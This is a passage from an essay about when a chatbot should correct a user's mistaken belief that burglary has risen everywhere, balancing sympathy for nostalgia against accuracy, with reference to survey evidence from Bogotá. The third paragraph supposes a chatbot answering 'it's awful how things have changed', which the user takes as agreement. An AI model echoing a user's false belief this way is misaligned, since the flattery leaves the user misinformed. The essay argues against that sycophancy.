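Some people will find these corrections officious. A person who says "I miss how safe our street felt" wants sympathy, and would be annoyed if a friend replied with the FBI's burglary rate. The American experiments support this complaint, because the correct figures didn't make people feel safer. Figures can also fail to address what the person means. Marketplace's *What do people think causes inflation?* (2024) quotes the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva as saying that people have "a very valid lived experience" that sometimes doesn't match official statistics.

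Often the chatbot has no reason to correct the user. If the user only says that they miss the old street, they have made no claim about burglary to correct. If they want help with a short story about a town where nobody locked the door, the chatbot should write the story. Batista and Griffiths make a similar exception for creative work, where matching the user's view is often the right thing to do.

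But the user in the example also said there was more burglary everywhere, and that is false. The chatbot can correct this in two sentences and then go back to asking about the street. It doesn't have to dispute how safe the user felt, explain the psychology of nostalgia or bring the subject up again if the user moves on. Stantcheva's point doesn't count against making the correction, since a person's experience of one street can be valid and still not show what happened in the whole country.

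A chatbot could offer only sympathy, saying that the street sounds lovely without endorsing the remembered trend. But it could just as easily write "it's awful how things have changed", which the user will reasonably take as agreement. Even if the chatbot carefully avoids commenting on the trend, the user may think it had no evidence to the contrary.

A mistaken belief about crime can also affect how people behave. In the Bogotá survey, close to 60% of people said they avoided using their phones in the street out of fear of crime, and half said they didn't go out at night. Some of this caution was probably sensible in a city with real crime, and a correction might not have changed it. But a user deciding whether to move house or let a child walk to school needs the figures much more than one who is reminiscing, so a chatbot should be more willing to interrupt.
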